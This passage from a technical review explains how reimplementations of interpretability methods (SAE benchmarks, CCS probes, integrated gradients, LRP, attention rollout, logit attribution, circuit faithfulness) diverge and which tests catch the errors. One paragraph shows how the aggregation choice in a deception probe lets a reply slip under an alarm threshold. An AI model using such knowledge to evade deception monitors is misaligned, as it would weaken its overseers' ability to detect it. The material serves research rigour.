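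Benchmarks standardize such choices, but only for people who use the same version. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics and was released with more than 200 SAEs to compare. Version 1.0 came out in March 2025, and according to the Neuronpedia page that had announced the beta (*SAEBench*, 2024), further tests changed some of the earlier findings. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later found that two of the metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, are too unreliable to use at their standard settings. Scores for how well a language model can explain latents have a similar weakness. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that most of the variation in these scores comes from choices in the scoring procedure, so a gap between two papers' scores may have little to do with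 their SAEs.

### Retraining a probe

A probe may take only a few lines of code, which a researcher may write for a single project. Outside readers have fewer chances to notice mistakes in that code than in a public SAE library.

Normalization matters most for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a probe for truth without labels. It turns each question into two statements, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". The probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimizes

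(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. A probe that only detects the word "yes" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 on every question, so its loss is exactly 0 even though it doesn't measure whether the answers are true.

CCS keeps the probe from simply detecting whether a statement says "yes" or "no" by subtracting the average activation from each group separately. If the activation along some direction is 5 for every "yes" and 1 for every "no", both become 0 and the probe can't use them. If a programmer instead subtracts the average over all the statements, which is 3, the values become 2 and −2, and the probe can still tell the groups apart. The training loss would be very low, but accuracy on balanced questions would be about 50 percent. A researcher might take that as evidence that the model has no internal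 representation of truth.

CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", since a consistent probe has the same loss if every probability p becomes 1 − p. One program might use the test labels to choose the better direction, and another might fix the direction in advance. The same probe could then score 80 percent in the first program and 20 percent in the second.

Libraries with different default settings can produce different probes from the same labelled data. The Python library scikit-learn penalizes large weights in logistic regression by default, but a hand-written PyTorch training loop has no such penalty unless the programmer adds one. Scikit-learn adds the penalty to the sum of the errors over all examples, so its relative strength falls as the dataset grows. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. If one program divides them by 10, the probe needs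 weights ten times as large to give the same scores, which makes the penalty 100 times as large.

Reusing a probe is risky when its trainer standardized each entry of the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose one entry has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the probe has weight 1 and bias 0. Activations of 11 and 8 become 0.5 and −1, and the probe returns 0.62 and 0.27. Without the standardization, it returns more than 0.999 for both and classifies both as true. Saving a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −5 would avoid the problem, because these give the same outputs on raw activations as the original probe gives on standardized ones.

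A deception probe has to combine many token scores into one verdict on a whole reply, and here too a short description of the method can be implemented in several ways. Suppose three tokens score 4, −1 and −1 before the probe converts scores to probabilities. Averaging the scores first gives a probability of 0.66, averaging the probabilities gives 0.51, and taking the highest gives 0.98. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, only the program that averages probabilities would fail to flag the reply.

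To test SAEs, Gao and colleagues train a separate probe on each latent for each of 61 classification tasks and keep the best probe for each task. They specify that each probe takes as input the latent's value before the activation function. A reimplementation that used the value after activation would give the probe 0 for every text on which the latent was inactive, so the probe could not tell those texts apart.

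## Why do two implementations of one attribution method disagree?

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, most attribution methods have no trained weights of their own. They apply a formula to the model, so any disagreement between two implementations must come from the formula or its settings. Names such as "integrated gradients" and "LRP" leave many of those settings unspecified, so two correct implementations can produce different attributions under the same name.

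### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

The gradient of an output is its change per very small change in an input. The simplest attribution, gradient × input, multiplies the two. It misses inputs whose effect has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

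where F is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a study of models that process eye movements, the baseline should give a neutral output. Many inputs fit that description. For an image, the baseline could be all black or an average picture, and for a language model it could be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding token.

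The function F = x₁x₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of 3. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 4.5. F is 0 at both baselines, so both sets of attributions correctly sum to 6, and checking the total can't distinguish them.

The number of steps matters because a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few points. For F = x² between 0 and 3, the exact attribution is 9. Code that takes the gradient at the end of each step gets 10.8 with five steps and 9.18 with 50, while code that takes it at the middle of each step gets 9 with any number of steps.

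Published libraries differ in this way. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) introduces innsight, an attribution package for R, and compares it with five Python libraries on 1,600 small, untrained networks. For plain gradients and gradient × input, results from the libraries that offered them mostly agreed to within 0.000001. For integrated gradients, deeplift disagreed with innsight because deeplift uses the middle of each step and innsight uses the end.

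Implementations can also differ in which output F they explain. By default, innsight explains the score before the final activation function rather than the probability. Suppose an input to a two-class model raises the score of class A by 1 and the score of class B by 2. The input counts in favour of A if F is A's score, but against A if F is A's probability.

Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, but it uses the whole difference at once instead of many small steps. If the input to a ReLU is −1 for the reference and 3 for the real example, the input changes by 4 and the output changes by 3, from 0 to 3. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule then multiplies by the ratio of these changes, 3/4. Another rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. The packages deeplift and innsight offer both rules, but the *DeepLift* documentation page for Captum,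 a widely used PyTorch library, lists only Rescale.

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several references. In the innsight comparison, Captum and innsight largely agreed on DeepSHAP results, while the shap library gave different ones. Most of the difference came from max pooling layers, which output the largest value in each group. In these layers, shap takes one maximum across the input and the reference together, while Captum and innsight take a separate maximum for each.

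These differences between libraries are deliberate. A more dangerous kind arises when a library doesn't recognise part of the model. DeepLIFT code typically keeps a list of non-linear layer types and treats everything else as linear. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows the problem on a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. tangermeme and Captum gave identical attributions for a simple output of that network. A second output used a custom layer that multiplied scores by their own softmax probabilities, and the layer was not on tangermeme's list. The sum of the attributions for that output differed from the correct total by 0.66 to 1.40. Adding the layer to the list reduced the error to about 0.0000001.

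The program warned about the size of the error but still returned the attributions. Captum has a similar list, which covers only "a small set of non-linearities" according to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*. A language model that uses a custom class for its activation function could therefore have the same problem.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) gives the governing idea, which is that the total relevance stays the same at every layer. For a linear unit with output z = Σ a_i w_i + b, the basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

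R_i = (a_i w_i / z) · R,

where R is the relevance that arrives at the unit. The ε-rule adds a small constant to z so that the code never divides by almost nothing. The α-β rule shares relevance among positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that differ by 1.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a unit with no bias, and the unit's relevance is 1. The basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. The α-β rule with α = 1.5 assigns them 1.5 and −0.5. Both results sum to 1, as LRP requires, but the negative input looks four times as important under the basic rule as under the α-β rule.

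A bias makes it less clear how to divide the relevance, because the bias doesn't come from any input. If this unit also has a bias of 1, its output and relevance are both 2. With α = 1.5, the positive input then gets 3 if the code leaves the bias out of the positive total and 2.25 if it includes it. In the innsight comparison, innsight's results for the α-β rule matched those of Captum and Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP. They differed significantly from those of the library innvestigate, but only on networks with biases, because innsight and innvestigate define the positive and negative parts of the bias differently.

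In practice, people mix the rules. For a network that classifies skin lesions, the innsight paper uses the α-β rule in the convolutional layers, the ε-rule in the dense layers and the basic rule in the pooling layers. If a paper reports only "LRP", readers can't tell which rules it used, and a library's defaults may not match them. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), which presents Zennit, said that Captum lacked rules for specific layer types, so its users had to do a lot of work to get the usual LRP settings. *Bridging the Gap* reports more than the method's name. It specifies Zennit and the ε-rule for LRP, and Captum for the other two methods.

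Agreement on a simple network is weak evidence that two programs will agree on a transformer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient × input, ε-LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT coincide or approximate one another under certain conditions. For example, LRP with the basic rule is the same as gradient × input in a network whose only non-linear function is ReLU. A test on such a network would pass even if someone had implemented one of these two methods instead of the other.

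Two operations in transformers, normalization and attention, make them disagree. If ε is ignored, scaling a vector up or down doesn't change its normalized output, so the gradient × input attributions at a norm always sum to zero. In the earlier RMSNorm example, (3, 4) became (0.85, 1.13). If a token's score is the second entry, 1.13, gradient × input assigns −0.41 and 0.41 to the two entries. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) calls the failure in LayerNorm "particularly severe" and fixes it by treating the scaling factor as a constant. The entries then get 0 and 1.13, which sum to the score.

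The same paper treats attention weights as constants. An attention head multiplies each value by a weight, so a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give an output of 2, and all the relevance goes to the value. A later method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance between the weight and the value. If the split is equal, each gets 1, and the weight's share continues back through the softmax to the query and key that produced it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes both versions. A token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere can get relevance through the attention weights under AttnLRP, but never when the weights are held constant.

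The code for these choices can be very short. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that programmers can implement LRP for transformers as gradient × input by changing only the product, normalization and activation layers. In PyTorch, one call marks a quantity as constant. If that call is missing from the normalization layer, the program still returns a number for every token but no longer computes LRP.

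*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to elementary operations instead of whole modules to make such errors less likely. A new kind of module then doesn't need a new rule, which should help with unfamiliar architectures, though someone still has to choose the rule for each operation.

### Rollout and the vision transformer reproduction

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributes to each output position. The usual implementation averages each layer's attention weights over its heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, rescales the rows to sum to 1, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

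Suppose an image has two patches and each attends only to the other in both of two layers. Without the identity matrix, rollout traces each output entirely to its own patch because the two swaps cancel, whereas including the matrix makes rollout trace each output equally to both patches. Some authors also change the matrices that rollout multiplies. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) applies rollout to attention already weighted by relevance.

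*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) measured how such differences can affect published scores. It set out to reproduce a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, which had used methods and code from a 2021 paper by Chefer and colleagues. The tests used 4,276 ImageNet images with known outlines of the main object. Each method produced a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the model, and the code compared the map with the outline.

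When the baseline scores didn't match, Kurek and colleagues ran the methods twice on unaltered images, once with the implementation choices of Chefer and colleagues and once with those in a demonstration notebook by Hu and colleagues. Each cell below gives the score Chefer and colleagues published, followed by the rerun scores with their choices and with the notebook's.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap (IoU) | Mean average precision |
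|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.84 / 67.87 / 67.87 | 46.37 / 46.37 / 46.37 | 80.24 / 80.24 / 80.24 |
| Rollout | 73.54 / 73.54 / 77.64 | 55.42 / 55.42 / 59.86 | 84.76 / 84.76 / 85.65 |
| GradCAM | 64.44 / 65.91 / 65.91 | 40.82 / 41.31 / 41.31 | 71.60 / 71.60 / 71.60 |
| LRP | 51.09 / 50.79 / 66.50 | 32.89 / 32.73 / 40.65 | 55.68 / 55.75 / 64.21 |
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 / 79.72 / 79.72 | 61.95 / 61.99 / 61.99 | 86.03 / 86.02 / 86.02 |

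LRP's pixel accuracy was almost 16 points higher with the notebook's version, enough to change its ranking against GradCAM, a gradient-based method. LRP was far behind GradCAM with the choices of Chefer and colleagues, but slightly ahead on pixel accuracy with the notebook's. Kurek and colleagues attribute the LRP and rollout differences to how the two codebases propagate relevance through the linear module. Restoring the original choices brought LRP to within 0.3 points of its published accuracy and reproduced all three rollout scores exactly.

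This is strong evidence that the code caused the gap, since the model and images were the same. The specific explanation is less certain, because standard rollout uses only attention weights and a rule for linear layers can't affect it. The notebook may have rolled out relevance-weighted attention, which would make its "rollout" a different method. Transformer Attribution, which combines gradients with relevance, didn't change at all, so the two codebases probably shared the relevance code for that method and differed only in the code for the others.

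The higher scores don't show that the notebook's version of LRP is better, because a heat map scores higher for covering the object. A classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful heat map would then score lower for highlighting the water.

For GradCAM, by contrast, Kurek and colleagues checked that the implementations were identical and still got 65.91, compared with 64.44 in the original paper. They suggest hardware as a possible cause. But mean average precision, the only one of the three metrics that doesn't depend on a cut-off between object and background, was 71.60 in both cases. The heat maps were therefore probably the same, and the difference more likely arose when the code applied the cut-off.

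### Two versions of a direct effect

The final norm complicates direct logit attribution (DLA), because its scaling factor depends on the whole residual stream. The usual solution is to store the factor from the original run and apply it to each component's output c:

DLA(c) = LN_cached(c) · W_U.

Another approach removes c from the final residual stream r and lets the norm recompute its factor:

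DE(c) = LN(r) · W_U − LN(r − c) · W_U.

This is the component's direct effect, the change in the logits that doesn't pass through any later layer. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent).

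A small example with RMSNorm shows where the gap comes from. Let the final stream be (3, 4), the sum of (3, 2) from component P and (0, 2) from component Q, and let the token's score again be the second entry after normalization, 1.13. With the stored factor, P and Q get 0.57 each. If the code instead removes Q and recomputes the norm, (3, 2) becomes (1.18, 0.78), so Q's direct effect is 1.13 − 0.78 = 0.35. Removing P leaves (0, 2), which becomes (0, 1.41), so P's direct effect is 1.13 − 1.41 = −0.28. P's effect is negative because, although P adds to the token's entry, it also makes the stream longer, and the norm shrinks a longer stream more.

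If s and s′ are the norm's divisors before and after the removal, L is the token's logit and we ignore biases, the gap has a simple form:

DE − DLA = (L − DLA)(1 − s/s′).

A slight change in the divisor matters when the logit is large. With a logit of 20 and a DLA of 0.3, a 1 percent drop in the divisor reduces the direct effect to about 0.1. The formula also suggests that the 49 percent isn't a fixed property of GPT-2 small. Centring the unembedding shifts L without changing any probability, so a study that centred it first could find a different gap on the same texts.

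Baroni and colleagues treat direct logit attribution (DLA) as an approximation of the direct effect, so they count the gap between the two as error. To confirm the source of the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work without LayerNorm, and the gap fell to zero. It was 58 percent in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, so the extra training doesn't explain the drop.

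There is a good case for calling DLA and the direct effect two quantities instead. DLA divides the logit the model produced into exact shares, so the two DLA values in the example sum to 1.13, the token's score. The direct effect describes what would happen if a component were missing. These effects don't have to add up to the score, and in the example they sum to 0.06. DLA is therefore the right quantity for finding shares of a total, and the direct effect is the right one for predicting the result of a removal. Computing either is valid, but using one for the other's purpose is an error.

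Two implementations can disagree because they compute different quantities under the same name. For example, if a programmer rewrites DLA so that the norm recomputes its factor, perhaps because that seems more accurate, the new code returns direct effects but is still called DLA. This is drift unless the documentation mentions the change. The OLMo-3 case was worse because the result was wrong under either definition.

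### What replaces the rest of the model?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a task. To test a circuit, they ablate, or disable, the rest of the model and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance that remains.

Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit in 2023. It is the part of GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John", and the circuit alone kept 87 percent of the gap between the two names' logits.

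Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how far that number depended on the test. They identified six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- what to put in place of an activation, such as zeros, noise, an average or the activation from another prompt
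- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies that they compared had all used different combinations.

On the GPT-2 circuit, alternative choices moved the score from 87 percent to values above 100 and below 0. Ablating connections instead of components raised it substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of the original test's averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position. The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. That would be hard to count as a success, since a faithful circuit should behave like the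 model rather than outperform it.

The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the gap between the names on two prompts is 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 100 percent, but dividing first and then averaging gives 138 percent. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real data when they divided first. Explained variance for SAEs has the same ambiguity. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts.

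The choice of ablation can also change what an experiment measures, as a result from another circuit shows. The task was to name an athlete's sport, out of three. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with an average, accuracy was about 33 percent, the same as random guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about someone who played a different sport, accuracy was 0 percent, because those activations supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. Someone who expected a disabled model to score 33 percent might look for a bug that isn't there.

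Which connections belong in a circuit depends on the ablation method, even when the network's program is known. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from code by other researchers, in which one connection carries only token positions. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection doesn't belong. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover the circuit fully when the answer key was based on zero ablation, but all three recovered it perfectly when the key was based on the kind of ablation they used.

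The problem is in the definition of faithfulness, so a larger model wouldn't remove it, although the experiments involved small models and circuits that are now several years old. Miller and colleagues released a library, AutoCircuit, that can replace activations with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts. But it leaves out some connections that the older ACDC code includes as placeholders, so comparing circuits between the two requires proportions of connections rather than raw counts.

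### What a shared benchmark fixes

In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, still described circuit metrics as "largely not standardized". Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark settles many of the choices by decree. It pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, takes replacement activations from that prompt, and defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

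where m is the gap between the logits of two answers, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

Earlier papers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so the benchmark gives each its own score. Both scores are calculated from circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections up to the whole model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best and a circuit that outperforms the model gets a worse score than one that matches it. A score well over 100 percent on the GPT-2 circuit would therefore be good under CPR and bad under CMD.

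Even a standardized test can favour one version of a method. Edge attribution patching, a fast way of estimating how much each connection matters, had a CMD of 0.03 on the GPT-2 name task with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the gap because the benchmark itself ablates with counterfactual activations, which favours circuits found the same way. A score of 0.29 is therefore a reason to check this setting before searching for a bug.

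The benchmark also separates two methods that could easily share a name. Both combine attribution patching with integrated gradients, using five steps, but one varies the model's inputs and the other varies its internal activations. They score almost the same on the name task. On easy science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, however, the version that varies inputs has a CMD of 0.11, and the version that varies activations has a CMD of 0.30.

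A good score isn't evidence that a fast method approximates the exact one well, either. On Qwen 2.5's version of the name task, exact patching of every connection had a CMD of 0.49, while the approximation that varies activations had 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suspect that exact patching scored worse because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that exact patching tests connections one at a time, whereas a circuit test removes many at once.

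*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three variants of edge attribution patching. This raised CPR on the GPT-2 name task to 2.11, compared with 1.85 for the best single variant. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen 2.5, the average scored only 0.79 while one of the variants scored 1.16, so researchers who average implementations still need to know how they differ.

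The teams uploaded their circuits, and the benchmark's own code scored them on private test data. Using the same scoring code for every team prevents the differences in calculating faithfulness that had made older results hard to compare. But the benchmark doesn't check the code that found the circuits. If a team accidentally used average activations instead of counterfactual ones, it would still receive a valid score, but for a different method from the one it had named.

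## Which tests can show that a reimplementation is right?

No test can prove that a reimplementation is right, but several cheap ones can each rule out particular errors, even when nobody has released reference code. They fall into four families:

- An *identity check* runs the method in a special case where it must change nothing or reduce to a known method.
- An *exactness test* checks an equality that the method's mathematics guarantees.
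- An *independent calculation* reaches the same answer by another route, or uses a model whose mechanism is already known.
- A *deliberately inserted bug* shows whether the other tests would notice a mistake.

### Changes that should change nothing

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. To check the code, a researcher can save an activation from a prompt and patch it back into a run on the same prompt, which should leave the logits unchanged. If two unpatched runs give identical logits, the patched run should match them exactly, so this test needs no tolerance. A difference means that the hook altered the array, perhaps by converting it to another number format.

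A patch that never takes effect also passes. A patch at the wrong layer passes if the code saves and writes at that same layer. Code broken by the change from tuples to tensors would pass too, because it would save the first prompt's activations and write them back to the same prompt.

Patching between two different prompts catches more errors than patching a prompt with its own activations. The researcher chooses two prompts with the same number of tokens, saves the second prompt's residual stream after one layer, at every position, and writes it into the same layer of a run on the first prompt. In a standard transformer, the later layers receive no other input, so the logits must equal the second prompt's. If the patch never takes effect, the logits still equal the first prompt's. If it reaches only one prompt in a batch, the logits for the other prompts are wrong. The equality fails in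 architectures that also pass token embeddings or earlier keys and values directly to later layers.

This test works at any layer, so it can't detect a wrong layer number. To detect that error, the researcher can subtract the residual stream before a layer from the stream after it. The difference should equal what that layer's attention and MLP modules added, which separate hooks can record. If the stream's hook is one layer off, the two won't match.

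Steering adds a multiple of some vector to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. If the multiple is zero, the logits must stay the same. Checking this catches a hook that overwrites the activation instead of adding to it. It can't catch a wrong direction, sign, layer or position, because a vector multiplied by zero has no effect wherever it is added. A better follow-up test adds the vector once and reads the activation immediately afterwards. The activation should have changed by that vector, up to rounding, at the intended positions and nowhere else.

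*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how little such a special case can cover. Li multiplied one SAE latent at a time by a factor and recorded which latents a TopK SAE selected at the next layer. A factor of 1 leaves the input as it was, so the selection never changed. On public SAEs, a factor of 0.9 changed it in 19 to 25 percent of cases, and a factor of 0 in 74 to 89 percent.

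Li's method, the margin graph, predicts every latent's new score and then selects the top k again, whereas the usual method keeps the old selection. Someone who reimplemented the margin graph but forgot the second selection would end up with the usual method. A test at a factor of 1 would not reveal the mistake, but at a factor of 0 the median relative error on one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs would be 0.739 instead of 0.121.

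Another identity check applies when an SAE's reconstruction ĥ replaces the activation h inside the model. Adding the error h − ĥ back to ĥ gives h, so the logits must match the original model's up to rounding. If the code computes the error on rescaled activations but adds it to unscaled ones, the logits will not match.

The check can't detect any fault in the SAE itself. If h is 5, a good SAE might return 4.8, leaving an error of 0.2, and a broken one might return 1, leaving an error of 4. In both cases the output and the error add up to 5. Running the model without the error term, and reporting how large that term is, would distinguish the good SAE from the broken one.

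The equality also holds only for the run that produced the error. Suppose a change in an earlier layer moves h from 5 to 7, and the good SAE's reconstruction from 4.8 to 6.5. The error is now 0.5, but code that reuses the old error of 0.2 would insert 6.7 instead of 7. Reusing the error may be a deliberate approximation, but the identity check doesn't test how accurate that approximation is.

### Contributions that must add up

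Integrated gradients has an exact property, called completeness, that a reimplementation can be tested against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proved that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and they advise developers to check this.

For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ at that point is the value of the other input, 3α. Multiplying it by the total change in x₁, which is 2, gives 6α. For x₂, the gradient is 2α and the change is 3, which also gives 6α. The average of 6α as α goes from 0 to 1 is 3, so each input gets an attribution of 3. The attributions sum to 6, which correctly matches f(2, 3) − f(0, 0).

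Suppose a program takes four steps and reads the gradient at the start of each, where α is 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average α is 0.375, so each input gets 2.25. The sum is 4.5, and the error shows up as a shortfall of 1.5 from the correct total of 6. Sundararajan and colleagues' printed formula reads the gradient at the end of each step, so with four steps it gives each input 3.75, for a sum of 7.5.

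Increasing the number of steps shows whether a gap is only an approximation error. The program that reads the start of each step gets 5.25 with eight steps and 5.625 with 16, so the gap halves each time the number of steps doubles. A gap that stays the same size has another cause. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

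Completeness is necessary but not sufficient, because a program that assigned all 6 to x₁ and nothing to x₂ would also pass the test. A programmer could easily write one by accidentally moving x₂ from 0 to 3 while x₁ is still 0. During that step f stays at 0, so x₂ is assigned nothing, and x₁ is assigned all 6 when it moves afterwards. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, satisfies completeness.

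Code will also pass this test, right or wrong, if it rescales its attributions to match the correct total. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which describes a variant that follows causal paths, avoids this by reporting raw attributions. It also measures the gap between their sum and the correct total for each example, then adds up the absolute values. In a plain average, gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel to zero.

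### How a total of 3.05 passed

Reblitz-Richardson's attribution of the refusal direction in OLMo-3, described earlier, had a completeness test with a minimum but no maximum. The test required the summed contributions to be at least 0.90 times the true value, so it accepted a sum that was 3.05 times that value.

The code had left out the RMSNorm that OLMo-3 applies to each block's output. For an attention block, that output is the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose two heads output (3, 0) and (1, 4). The sum is (4, 4) and its root mean square is 4, so with gains of 1 the block adds (1, 1) to the residual stream. In the first entry, the heads' raw outputs add up to 4, although the block contributed only 1.

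The remedy is to multiply each head's output by the same factor that the norm applied to the sum:

g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε),

where x is the block's summed output and γ is the gain. In the example g is 1/4, so the heads get 0.75 and 0.25 along the first entry, which add up to 1. Normalizing each head separately would give 1.41 and 0.34. That sum is 1.76, so completeness would expose this mistake too.

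A minimum is enough if the only concern is that the code has left something out, but a test of equality must also catch values that are too high. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the minimum with a range of 0.90 to 1.10, which excludes the ratio of 3.05. The corrected code passes, and a separate unit test confirmed the added step to within 10⁻⁹. Llama and Qwen models give ratios of about 1.0 even without that step, so testing only those models would not have revealed the error.

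Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would also have made the total 1.0, but the share credited to the MLPs would still have been wrong, because the norm rescales each block by a different factor.

The new band is still loose for quantities that should be equal. Code could omit a component worth 5 percent of the total, or contain two errors that nearly cancel, and still pass. Since the corrected ratio is 0.9999, a tolerance of 0.001 might work on this model. Comparing each block's contributions with the vector that block wrote would be stricter still, because errors in different blocks could no longer cancel.

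### Exact because of an error term

Attribution graphs show which latents affect which others on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build them in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders, which imitate the MLPs using sparse latents. With their largest set of transcoders, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts.

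One method for studying a single prompt with transcoders adds an error node for each MLP output, equal to the true output minus the transcoders' reconstruction. It also holds the attention patterns and the normalization layers' scaling factors at their values from the original run. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly, and each latent's value before its activation function is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide an open implementation in *circuit-tracer*.

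The second equality is a good test because a programmer can compute the latent's value directly from the transcoder and compare. Suppose two earlier latents have activations of 2 and 1 and connect to the target with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1.

Ameisen and colleagues define a connection's contribution as activation times weight, but their printed formula sums only the weights. Someone who copied the formula would get 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the test would fail.

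Correct code can also fail if the test leaves out the biases. The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe add a bias before the activation function, and this bias isn't a node in the graph. If it is −0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 while the contributions still add up to 1.1. The test also has to include biases that enter the residual stream. It should be run before pruning, which removes minor nodes. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune nine tenths of the nodes and lose 20 percent of the behaviour explained, so totals in a pruned graph fall short even when the code is right.

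The error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so even transcoders with random weights would satisfy both equalities. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and they test the mechanism separately by perturbing latents and comparing the effects with the graph. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. Anyone who publishes a graph should therefore report what share of its flow starts there.

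An equality that holds only in an artificial setting can still serve as a test. Li proves that the margin graph is exact when the part of the model between the two SAEs is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). A programmer could replace that part with a random matrix, zero one latent, and compare the predicted latents with recomputed ones. Any mismatch beyond rounding error would indicate a bug. On the real model, a median error of 0.121 is normal, so a small bug could go unnoticed.

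### A second route to the same number

Finite differences check a derivative by making a small change to an input and measuring the effect on the output. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), raising x₁ by 0.01 gives 6.03 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 5.97. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by the distance of 0.02 gives 3, the correct derivative with respect to x₁.

Changing each input of a language model separately would take too long. Instead, the programmer picks a random direction u and a small step s and checks that

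[f(x + su) − f(x − su)] / 2s ≈ ∇f(x) · u,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient from the code under test. This takes two runs of the model however many inputs it has, and a few random directions will reveal most errors in a gradient. As in the J-lens checks, float64 avoids trouble with rounding.

A finite-difference check can reject correct code if the method alters the gradient by design. Attribution graphs and some forms of LRP treat a norm's scaling factor as a constant. When RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), the derivative of the second output with respect to the second input is 0.28 with the factor held constant and 0.10 without. Finite differences on the ordinary model give 0.10. To test the method's code, the programmer has to hold the factor at its original value in the perturbed runs too.

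A gradient check also doesn't test whether the programmer chose the right function to differentiate, or whether any averaging that follows is correct, as the GPT-2 port of the J-lens showed.

Performing an intervention gives an independent check on a method that approximates its effect. Li compared every prediction with the latents from a real rerun. Rerunning was faster than the margin graph at the numbers of interventions timed, so running time is a poor reason not to check at least a sample of cases.

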